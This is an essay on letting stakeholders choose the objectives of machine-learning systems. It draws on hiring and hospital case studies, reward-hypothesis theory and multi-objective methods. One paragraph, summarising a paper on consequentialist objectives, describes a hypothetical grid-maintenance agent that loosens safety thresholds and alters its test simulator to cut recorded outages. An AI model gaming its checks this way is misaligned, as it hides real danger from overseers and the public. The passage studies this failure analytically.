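# Participatory Design of Objectives for Machine Learning Systems

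## What an objective is and who chooses it today

In machine learning, developers build software by having a computer derive the rules for a task from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. To do this, they must give the computer a number to improve, such as how often it mislabels photographs or how many minutes people spend on a site. This number is the system's objective, and training makes it as large or as small as possible. The company or public body that builds or owns the system usually chooses the objective. Participatory design of objectives attempts to let stakeholders choose it instead, or at least share in the choice. A stakeholder is anyone whose life the system's decisions affect, including people who never use it. For example, a patient whom a hospital's software passes over is as much a stakeholder as the doctor who reads its output.

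### The parts of a system that ranks job applicants

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used a large American company's records to build several systems that rank job applicants to decide whom to interview. The company recruits for business and data analysis jobs. It receives about 200 applications per opening, and its recruiters reject 95% of applicants on the résumé alone.

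The data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 and included each applicant's education, work history and demographics, along with the result for those the company interviewed. The company presumably wanted good workers, but it had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants from the years that supplied the training data. The researchers therefore counted an applicant as good if the company would hire that person after an interview. This is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects the managers' biases.

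The objective was to choose interviewees so that as many as possible got a job. Each system also had a constraint, which is a limit it must respect however well it scores on the objective. It could pick only as many people as the recruiters had actually interviewed that month. Training produces a formula that turns an application into a score, and the company would interview the people with the highest scores. People made all of these choices before training began, and the data did not dictate any of them.

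### How the objective enters training

In supervised learning, the commonest kind, the system predicts a known outcome and the objective is a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Suppose a model gives an applicant an 80% chance of being hired. One standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the company hires her the loss is 0.22, and if it doesn't the loss is 1.61. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small:

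R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is what the system knows about a person, f(X) its prediction, Y the outcome, ℓ the loss, and E the average over the data. The average covers only the people in the data, and *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) covers what happens when they differ from the people the system will be used on. This problem is severe in hiring, because the company learned outcomes only for the applicants it interviewed, 2,617 of the 48,719 in the training years.

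In reinforcement learning the system takes actions and receives a reward, a number, for each. The objective is the expected total reward, and training improves the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For the applicant ranker, the reward for an interview is 1 if a hire follows and 0 if not, minus the cost of interviewing; the reward for passing someone over is zero. Since the total over time is what counts, an interview also has value for what it reveals about similar applicants later. One of the systems that Li and colleagues built therefore added an exploration bonus:

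score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose records look unlike those already in the training data, where the prediction is least certain.

For some tasks, such as writing a chatbot's answers, nobody can write down a satisfactory loss or reward. Developers then train from human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

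The usual link between preferences and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores one response 2 points above another, it gives an 88% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the loss −log P(preferred over rejected), then use the learned reward to train the language model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes this last step as maximising the average learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

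Only differences between rewards matter in this formula. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the reward model a proxy. It adds that the labels may come from ordinary annotators, experts, automatic checkers or other AI systems, and that the source affects what the model can learn. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Choosing the raters and writing their instructions therefore helps determine the objective, though it can look like an administrative detail. Human ratings are also only one part of current training methods, which Lambert says include training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

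### Different objectives, different winners

Li and colleagues compared the applicants whom each system would have picked in 2018 and early 2019 with those whom the recruiters did pick.

| Method of choosing interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Prediction plus exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |
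| Prediction with a demographic quota | 18.6% | about 10% (estimate) |

The prediction-only system and the system with the bonus both count hires, but the first aims for the most likely hire now and the second for hires over the long run. That difference was enough to make Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews almost six times as large. Asian applicants' share fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% with the bonus. The choice of proxy also mattered. When the researchers trained the prediction-only system on job offers instead of completed hires, the Black and Hispanic share fell below 2%.

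The hiring rates for the machine-picked groups are somewhat uncertain because the company never interviewed most of those people. The researchers inferred the rates from similar applicants who did get interviews. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the researchers found no sign that strict recruiters chose better candidates than lenient ones, which supports the inference. The quota probably performed poorly largely because it forced the system to match the make-up of the applicant pool within every batch of 100 applications, however strong or weak the minority applicants in that batch were.

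A clearer example comes from American health care, where hospitals use software to find patients who need extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product that predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores than their health warranted. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers retrained the software to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, HealthExec reported.

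*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* calls this kind of mismatch label bias and identifies two causes. Some goals, such as a person's true criminal behaviour, are impossible to observe. Others, such as detailed health needs, are measurable, but practical barriers prevent anyone from collecting the data. In the second case, people who object to a proxy can ask the owner to measure the goal itself.

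### Kasy's argument about who chooses

The economist Maximilian Kasy builds a political argument on these mechanics in the book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) and a later policy brief. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. Kasy thinks the harm such systems cause usually comes from conflict between people who want different things, whereas most public criticism attributes it to systems missing their objective or to someone measuring the objective badly. For example, some employers screen job candidates to filter out those likely to join a union, and applicants lose jobs when this filter works as intended. Kasy summarises the conflict as "Who gets to pick this number?" in an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality.

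The health-care case fits this less well than the union filter does. The product's stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs, and cost was a poor measure of those needs, so this was the kind of measurement error that Kasy regards as a distraction. Both kinds of problem clearly occur. Still, it took outside researchers with unusual access to the data to discover the error, and the patients who were missing out never had a say in the use of cost as a proxy.

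Kasy argues that whoever controls the "means of prediction" (data, computing power, expertise and energy) chooses the objective. The case is strong for language models. Their prediction error falls as developers add data and computing power, but with diminishing returns. Kasy cites an estimate by researchers at Google DeepMind in which the reducible part of the error shrinks with model size raised to the power 0.34 and with the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. At those rates, doubling a model's size removes only about a fifth of the error that size can remove. Competing therefore takes enormous spending, and Kasy puts the money raised by OpenAI alone at $57.9 billion by early 2026. Universities and other non-commercial groups cannot match this spending. On this account, owners' values enter most explicitly when developers write the criteria for human ratings.

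People cannot protect themselves by withholding their own data. A health insurer can learn from volunteers which traits predict a disease, while fully protecting every volunteer's identity, and then refuse cover to everyone who has those traits. The harm comes from the pattern, which the insurer can learn without any particular person's record. Kasy concludes that individual rights over data are not enough and that the people affected need collective control over objectives, for instance through randomly selected citizens' councils.

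The argument that whoever owns the inputs chooses the objective is weaker for ordinary decision systems. Li and colleagues say most firms could build their applicant rankers from modest administrative records with accessible tools. An employer who uses one can choose its objective mainly because the employer owns the records and controls the hiring, and employers had that power long before machine learning. Ownership is also not the only influence on the objective. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of Kasy's book, lists workers, consumers and several branches of law among the forces that Kasy himself expects to constrain owners.

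The economist David Autor (2026), in *Kasy, Maximilian. The Means of Prediction*, a largely admiring review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, calls Kasy's reframing "almost self-evidently correct". He particularly values the reply to those who say AI is too complicated for the public, which is that a person can vote on who has right of way at a crosswalk without being an automotive engineer. But Autor asks why AI needs a political theory when breakfast cereal does not, given that customers can refuse to buy either. Kasy responds by comparing the way firms build AI to enclosure, the conversion of English common land into private property. Firms have taken writing, pictures and personal traces that people left in the open and turned them into privately controlled models.

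Autor finds the comparison compelling but notes that Kasy never fully settles whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general. Enclosure explains much more about language models than about an applicant ranker that runs on a company's own files. The power behind systems like the ranker is probably ordinary corporate power, but machine learning adds an explicit objective. A law could require the owner to disclose that objective, as Kasy proposes, and people could then argue about a definite quantity instead of guessing at a manager's motives.

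### Where participatory design came from

In Autor's summary, participatory design gives citizens a "mere consulting role" that powerful interests often overrule, and Kasy wants more for them. Participatory design began with larger ambitions. In 1970 the annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union called for a study of new technology from the workers' point of view, and the resulting project ran from 1971 to 1973. According to *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975), it was the first major research project in Norway that a trade union conducted without the employers. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who co-developed the programming language SIMULA, worked with the union's leaders and members. According to *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996), their collaboration led to a national agreement that gave unions rights in decisions about the design and introduction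 of workplace technology.

A Swedish project called DEMOS ran from 1975 to 1979. Union members at a locomotive repair shop asked the project's researchers for help because they disliked the times that a new computer planning system allotted to their tasks. Kuhn and Winograd recount that, after working together for a while, the two groups came to see the allotted times as minor compared with two assumptions built into the system, that work needed less skill and that planning belonged to management alone. The union did its own investigation of production planning and used its findings in bargaining.

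These projects had failings that bear on objectives. UTOPIA, which began in 1981, developed page-layout tools with Nordic graphic workers, using paper mock-ups because formal system descriptions had proved too abstract. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, argue that it served those workers at the expense of women and unskilled men in the same trade, including the typists who keyed in journalists' copy. The vendor also ran short of money before it could finish a commercial product. Participation gave one group a say in the design, but it did not include all the affected groups or ensure a finished product.

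Most participation in AI today has less force than the Norwegian agreement had. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most efforts start after developers have made the central design decisions, and that most inform or consult people without sharing control.

Doing better requires answering three questions. What objectives can people write when a company has tens of thousands of applications but only a few hundred performance ratings? What changes when they have several objectives, such as a high hiring rate and a representative list of interviewees? And what does a fair process require if the typists are to have a say alongside the graphic workers, and their joint decision is to bind the owner?

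## Finding out which goals can be written as something to optimise

Stakeholders who meet to choose an objective will bring goals such as fair treatment, good service and respect. Before they weigh these against each other, they need to know which ones a developer can train a system to pursue. Even if AI systems maximise a single, measurable objective, as *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) assumes, they may not be limited to a narrow range of goals.

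That claim could mean that some goals can't be expressed as a quantity, that people could express them but nobody can measure them well enough to train a system, or that owners leave out goals they could measure because pursuing them costs money. The difference matters because a better formula won't help if the data is missing, and better data won't help if the owner has no interest in using it.

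### What a reward can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied which goals can be written as something to optimise through the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number, the reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A history is a finite sequence of things that the system observes and does, and a prospect is a lottery over histories, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. The notation is as follows:

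- A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B that they are equally good.
- pA + (1 − p)C is a prospect that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.
- t·A is prospect A with one extra step, t, in front of it.

A reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
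|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Preferences don't run in circles |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for p between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same third prospect into both sides leaves the ranking alone |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle |
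| Temporal γ-indifference | (t·A + γB)/(1 + γ) ~ (t·B + γA)/(1 + γ), where γ depends on t | An earlier step can shrink the gap between two futures but can't reverse it |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give every complete history a utility, u, and the reward for a step could then be the amount by which that step raises u. But calculating such a reward might take a perfect memory of everything that had happened so far. With the fifth axiom, the reward can depend on the latest step alone, which makes it what researchers call a Markov reward. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom is

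u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Bowling and colleagues show that ordinary goals can break these axioms when they include constraints. Their argument can be restated for hiring. Suppose a company wants as many hires as possible, but must on average meet a target for interviewing applicants from under-represented groups. Plan A produces 10 hires and exactly meets the target. Plan B produces 20 hires and misses the target by 10 interviews. Plan C produces no hires and beats the target by 10. The company has to prefer A to B. Now suppose the company tosses a coin to choose between A and C, or between B and C. A-or-C averages 5 hires and beats the target by 5 interviews, while B-or-C averages 10 hires and exactly meets the target. The company now prefers the mixture that contains B, which violates independence. A stricter constraint, which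 the system must never breach, violates continuity, because no gamble with even a tiny chance of a breach can be as good as a safe plan.

Developers can still use constraints, but must state them separately when they can't fold them into a single reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several kinds of goals that express more than a Markov reward can, including constrained goals, lexicographic goals (which put one aim strictly ahead of another) and satisficing goals (which aim for a result that is good enough). Dynamic programming, the standard technique for planning over many steps, still works for constrained goals, but Abel and Ho mark the techniques available for satisficing as unknown.

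Completeness is the axiom most likely to cause problems for a group of stakeholders. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that it excludes goals that people consider incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and experiences that share no common measure, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. A reward can represent two things as equally good, but it can't represent someone having no view on how they compare. They add that independence excludes some attitudes to risk, as the Allais paradox illustrates. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence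 requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. They advise continuing to use rewards while staying aware of these limits and open to other ways of describing goals.

The objection that some goals can't be compared seems weaker than it first looks when a system has to act. A hospital with one free place in a care programme gives it to somebody, whether or not anyone thinks the patients' claims are comparable, and a doctor choosing without software would face the same problem. Using a reward, however, fixes the choice in advance, for everyone, with a number. That number is a decision about how to act and shouldn't be treated as a discovery about what justice is worth. If stakeholders don't want to decide in advance, the system can present both options and leave the choice to a person.

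### One desired behaviour, or a ranking of all behaviours

How much a reward can express also depends on what people mean by a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three definitions: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths a system might take through its environment. It proves that, under each definition, there are tasks no Markov reward can capture.

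A goal is easy to write as a reward when it is to follow one particular policy. If the environment is known and has finitely many situations, the developer can give the system a reward of 1 for every action that matches the policy and 0 for every other action. Any policy that behaves differently will receive less reward, except that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in situations that never arise, which hardly matters in practice. But someone must already know the right action in every situation, which leaves the system little to work out.

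The trouble starts when several policies are acceptable and the right action in one situation depends on the action in another. Suppose a van with medical supplies can visit either the north or the south of a town on Monday, and again on Tuesday. Residents don't mind which side comes first, as long as both get a visit. Let M(N) be the reward for going north on Monday, T(S) the reward for going south on Tuesday, and so on. The four possible schedules earn:

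| Schedule | Total reward |
|---|---|
| North, then south | M(N) + T(S) |
| South, then north | M(S) + T(N) |
| North twice | M(N) + T(N) |
| South twice | M(S) + T(S) |

The two fair schedules together earn as much as the two unfair ones, because both sums contain the same four numbers. So the developer can't choose numbers that make each fair schedule score higher than each unfair one. The main counterexample in Abel and colleagues has the same structure. The preference for fair schedules violates the fifth axiom, because changing Monday's visit reverses which visit is better on Tuesday.

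A single reward without memory can't express taking turns, but the goal can still be written as something to optimise. The system can record where the van went on Monday, and the developer can set a reward of 1 for visiting the other side on Tuesday. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the same pattern can be expressed with a reward machine, which keeps track of the stage a task has reached, or with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must eventually happen. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards used side by side can pick out any set of policies that contain no randomness.

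A ranking of policies gives more information than a set of acceptable ones, which matters because systems often fall short of the best policy. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best route, but it leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Stakeholders similarly have to decide which failures they could live with. But nobody can rank every policy, because even 30 situations with two possible actions in each allow more than a billion policies. People can compare a few examples or state general principles, and someone has to extrapolate from those.

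Once people have stated a task precisely, a computer can use Abel and colleagues' method to find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, in a reasonable time. They tried the method on batches of 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to how often real requests would fail, since people's requests usually have some pattern. A more practical limitation is that the method needs a full description of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward that captures residents' wishes in one town may fail in another.

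### Choices inside the optimisation problem

For most stakeholder goals, measurement problems will arise long before any conflict with an axiom. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines the choices people make when they turn a real situation into an optimisation problem. Such a problem has an objective, constraints and a decision variable, which is whatever the system can change.

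Choosing a decision variable involves assumptions about what can change and who should be in control, though it can look like a technical matter. A model for setting a regulatory fine might treat the fine as one amount in dollars. This leaves out the officials and procedures that produce fines, and assumes that whoever uses the model should be in control. Similarly, Li and colleagues' applicant rankers could select whom to interview, but could not change the number of interviews, the job's pay or where the company advertised it. An applicant who thought one of these was the real problem could not have fixed it by changing the objective.

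Writing a goal as a constraint rather than an objective can also change the result. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies might maximise profit under a contract that requires some service to low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of service. A constraint gives no reason to exceed the minimum, so the best plan under the objective often only just meets it. Similarly, a property developer who must include some rent-stabilised homes will tend to build as few as the rule allows. A car designed for safety alone would stay parked, which illustrates the opposite error of making an objective out of something that should be a constraint.

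An objective can also leave out a goal altogether. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. Outsiders can't tell from the objective whether its designer overlooked the workers or ignored them on purpose, so they need other evidence of how the company chose it.

Even a goal that makes it into the objective may suffer from bad measurement, because optimisation tends to favour options whose scores are too high by mistake. Laufer and colleagues recount that when investors tried Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio, it did worse than human decisions, and worse even than dividing the money equally. The assets with the highest expected returns tended to be those with the largest measurement errors, so investors who followed the method bought too much of them. A system that picks the top few from thousands of job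 applicants has the same weakness if its scores are noisy.

### What happens to a goal that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study omitted goals. In the model, people care about several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the objective includes only some of them. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the system can give up a little of that feature to get more of one the objective includes.

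A small example shows the size of the effect. A clinic divides 9 hours of staff time between three services, which get a, b and c hours. The true value to patients is

V = √a + √b + √c, with a + b + c = 9

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a service does less good than the one before. The best division is 3 hours each, which gives a value of 5.20. Suppose the third service is home visits and nobody records their results, so the objective is only √a + √b. The system assigns 4.5 hours to each of the other services and none to home visits. The true value is then 4.24, 18% below the best.

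The damage may take time to appear. If the clinic starts with 1, 1 and 7 hours, the true value is 4.65. Moving time from home visits to the other two services at first raises the true value, which reaches 5.20 when each service has 3 hours. After that, the objective's score keeps rising, from 3.46 to 4.24, while the true value falls to 4.24, lower than at the start. A manager who checked the results halfway through would have concluded that the objective was working. In the researchers' own simulation of a system that recommends online content, the true value also rises at first, levels off and then falls.

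The clinic's loss has a limit, because scrapping home visits can lose no more value than the visits provided. If the true value were ln a + ln b + ln c, it would fall without limit as c approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall a long way. An omission may do little harm if the missing feature doesn't compete with the measured ones, but the model largely rules this out by assumption.

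A rough constraint can recover much of the loss. If the clinic guarantees one hour of home visits, the system chooses 4, 4 and 1, with a value of 5.00, which recovers about four-fifths of it. The clinic doesn't need to know how much good the visits do, because it only has to count the hours. A constraint like this is often the best way to protect something that people value but can't easily measure.

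Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the objective as circumstances change. At each stage it should contain the features for which a little more effort would do the most good. When the clinic spends 1, 1 and 7 hours on its three services, extra time would do the most good in the first two, so leaving out home visits is correct. At 3 hours each, extra time would do equal good in all three, and people should stop optimising or write a new objective. This approach guarantees improvement if people can respond quickly relative to how fast the system changes the world, and if the system doesn't waste the resources it takes from omitted features. Someone also has to notice when home visits are running short, and the patients who depend on them will probably notice first.

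### What owners find cheap or profitable

Owners sometimes leave a goal out of the objective even though they could measure it. When Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the hospital software to predict health along with cost, most of the racial bias disappeared. The objective could therefore have included health, because the data existed and a model could be trained to predict it.

Kasy argues that if companies mainly maximise profit, well-meaning managers and engineers can change an objective only in ways compatible with profit, and larger changes need pressure from outside. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a company's board deciding what to do with its earnings. Even with the same optimisation method, a board without union representatives might put investors first and pay dividends, while a board with them might spend more on wages.

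In practice, ease of measurement and profit often favour the same goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an imaginary content platform with four goals: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers choose revenue and quality. A commercial platform would have reason to include revenue even if well-being were just as easy to measure, so it is hard to say how much ease of measurement influenced the choice.

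One way to find out whether a missing goal can be written as something to optimise is to ask whether a different owner, with the same data and tools, would pursue it. For city transport the answer is clearly yes, since a public agency could maximise access with the same information about routes and passengers. The answer is less clear for community well-being because a public owner would face the same measurement problem, though it might be more willing to pay for regular surveys.

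Profit doesn't explain every institutional choice. According to an account that Laufer and colleagues quote, office politics was probably the main reason many financial firms avoided portfolio-optimisation software, because using it well would have meant reorganising the firm. A new owner doesn't remove the other limits either. For example, a citizens' council that wants rejected applicants to feel respected still needs some evidence of whether they do.

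### A judge that reads written principles

Optimisation may also suit goals that have no formula. Developers of language models can write principles in ordinary language, have one model judge another's answers by those principles, and use the verdicts to train the model that answered. A system could learn tact this way although nobody can define tact mathematically, much as students learn to write from teachers who have no formula for a good essay.

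The reply also addresses omissions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts between people, which can't cover every situation either. Human workers fill the gaps with their knowledge of what their community considers wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems need a way to do the same. A judge that has learned from a large amount of human writing could supply part of this knowledge.

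But the judge still returns a score, or a choice between two answers that training converts into a score. Suppose the principles call for both honesty and kindness, and one answer is very honest but rather unkind, while another is the reverse. The principles may not rank the two qualities, but if the judge gives the first answer 7 points and the second 6, training will favour honesty. The scores settle a trade-off that the stakeholders left open, without showing them how it was settled. The stakeholders could find out by giving the judge many pairs of answers that differ only in these two qualities and recording its choices.

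Measurement remains a problem too, because the judge can assess only what developers show it. A judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect whether six months of comforting conversations have left someone lonelier, so a principle about people's lives is in effect applied only to text. Written principles widen the range of goals that people can put into training, but training still reduces those goals to a single number, and the owner still chooses the judge, edits the principles and decides how much the scores count beside other objectives.

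Optimising any fixed score raises a further concern when the system is very capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) includes rewards based on a written constitution among the objectives its results cover. In one of its examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Recorded outages fall while the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows.

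Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain if a highly capable system is to pursue it safely:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D increases as acceptable performance rises further above what the system would achieve with an arbitrary objective. In a complex world p is tiny, perhaps one in a million or less, so the amount of information required is impractically large. With less information, the system does worse than one that knows nothing about the world or about what people want.

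The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other or, in an extended version, of any outcome outside its group. Human preferences have much more structure than this, and a judge trained on human writing can use it, so the theorem probably overstates how much information people would have to supply. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this kind of generalisation would be enough. They also prove that a rough objective can do good if developers limit how hard the system optimises it. One way is to penalise the system for drifting from the starting model, as developers already do when they train on human ratings.

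### Sorting a list of goals

Before stakeholders argue about priorities, they can sort their goals by asking four questions about each one, in this order.

1. Would any version of the system satisfy the person who raised the goal? If not, the goal is a reason not to build, and the group should deal with it before discussing the details. Laufer and colleagues note that refusing to use a tool is sometimes the right choice, especially when people disagree about its objectives.
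2. Is there a limit that the system must respect whatever the benefits of crossing it, and can someone check that it does? If so, the goal is a constraint. The group should set the limit at a level it would be content to get, since the system may deliver no more than that.
3. Is more of it better, and can someone measure it, or a reasonable proxy, often enough to train a system? If so, it can go into the objective. The group should write down what the proxy misses and who would be the first to notice.
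4. Can a person recognise it in a particular case, even though nobody can score it reliably? Then it needs human judgement, from a named person with the power to overrule the system.

For a system that ranks job applicants, the result might look like this.

| Goal | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Interview people who will do the job well | Objective | Performance ratings are a proxy, though only for people the company hires |
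| Don't screen out likely union members | Constraint | An auditor can check whether they score lower than similar applicants |
| Give unusual careers a fair hearing | Human judgement | A recruiter may see a good reason for a gap that the data can't explain |
| Don't let software decide who gets a chance to earn a living | Reason not to build | No objective or constraint would meet the objection |

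Some goals belong both in the constraints and in the objective. A company could set a minimum share of interviews for under-represented applicants and also reward the system for exceeding it. An owner will often prefer the minimum alone, because it limits how much they must give up for the goal. Stakeholders should therefore sort the goals themselves, or at least see how the owner sorted them. They will usually find that several goals qualify for the objective, and these may conflict.

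## Handling several goals at once

When more than one goal belongs in the objective, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Multi-objective optimisation is a set of methods for making that decision openly. These methods score each goal separately for as long as possible, so people can compare what the options would achieve before anyone combines the scores into a single number.

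Suppose a town has one medical van and two districts, north and south, and wants to treat as many patients as possible in each. The van can spend the day in the north (option A), visit both districts and lose time on the road (B), or spend the day in the south (C). The numbers of patients treated, with the north first, are

A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4), C = (0, 10)

Each pair is a vector of scores, one per goal. In reinforcement learning, each entry in a policy's vector is the expected total of a separate reward.

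One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates a badly planned route that treats three patients in each district, so the town can discard that route without debating priorities, provided the scores include everything people care about. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on it because switching from any one of them to another leaves one district worse off. The town therefore needs a rule for choosing among them.

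### Four rules for picking a point

The usual way to choose is to combine the scores into one number, which is called scalarisation. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formally defines several alternatives to the weighted sum. For the van, they are as follows, where v₁ and v₂ are the scores for north and south, and w is the north's weight, between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
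|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w·v₁ + (1 − w)·v₂ | A if w is above 0.5, C if it is below |
| Worst goal first | Maximise the smaller of v₁ and v₂ | B |
| Thresholds | Maximise the number of goals that reach a set minimum | B, if the minimum is 3 patients per district |
| Strict priority | Maximise v₁, and use v₂ only to break ties | A |

No choice of weights selects B. Its weighted sum is always 4, while A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w), and at least one of those is always 5 or more. If B treated 6 patients in each district, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A town that tried many different weights would see only A and C, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

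The rules also differ morally. A weighted sum fixes how much gain in one goal makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, treating one more patient in the north makes up for treating one fewer in the south, no matter how few are treated there already. This rule is reasonable for a town that only wants to treat as many people as possible, since it ranks B, which treats 8 patients, below the others, which treat 10.

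Under the worst-goal-first rule, a gain counts only if it improves the goal that is doing worst. The rule would choose treating 4 patients in each of two districts over treating 3 in one and 100 in the other. It also needs scores on a common scale. If one goal were patients treated and the other were money saved, someone would first have to decide how many pounds saved are worth one patient treated.

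Thresholds express the idea that some level of service is enough, but the results depend on where people set them. With a minimum of 5 patients per district, B would meet neither threshold and come last, because a near miss counts the same as no service. Skalse and Abate also cover a constraint rule, which requires a minimum on one goal and then maximises another.

Under strict priority, no gain on the second goal can make up for even the smallest loss on the first. The second goal affects the decision only when options tie exactly on the first, which almost never happens with estimated scores. People sometimes talk about safety as a strict priority, but they may mean something closer to a minimum level of safety.

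### Fairness on average or in each case

The town could also toss a coin each morning between A and C. On average this treats 5 patients in each district, which beats B on both goals. On any given day, however, one district gets nothing. The worst-goal-first rule can therefore give two answers:

- Average first, then apply the rule: the toss scores min(5, 5) = 5, and B scores 4.
- Apply the rule to each day, then average: the toss scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, and B scores 4.

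The order doesn't affect a weighted sum. With equal weights, the toss scores 5 and B scores 4 either way. Under other rules, the order can reverse the decision. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both goals, yet scores zero every time it runs.

The right order depends on what the outcome means to the people affected. Residents who need a routine check-up can wait a day and would do better with the toss, or with a schedule of alternate days that gives the same average without the luck. Someone with an urgent problem needs the van today. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar contrast. A company that edits large numbers of videos every day can judge its servers on average speed and power use, but a patient who goes through a treatment once gains nothing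 from a good average.

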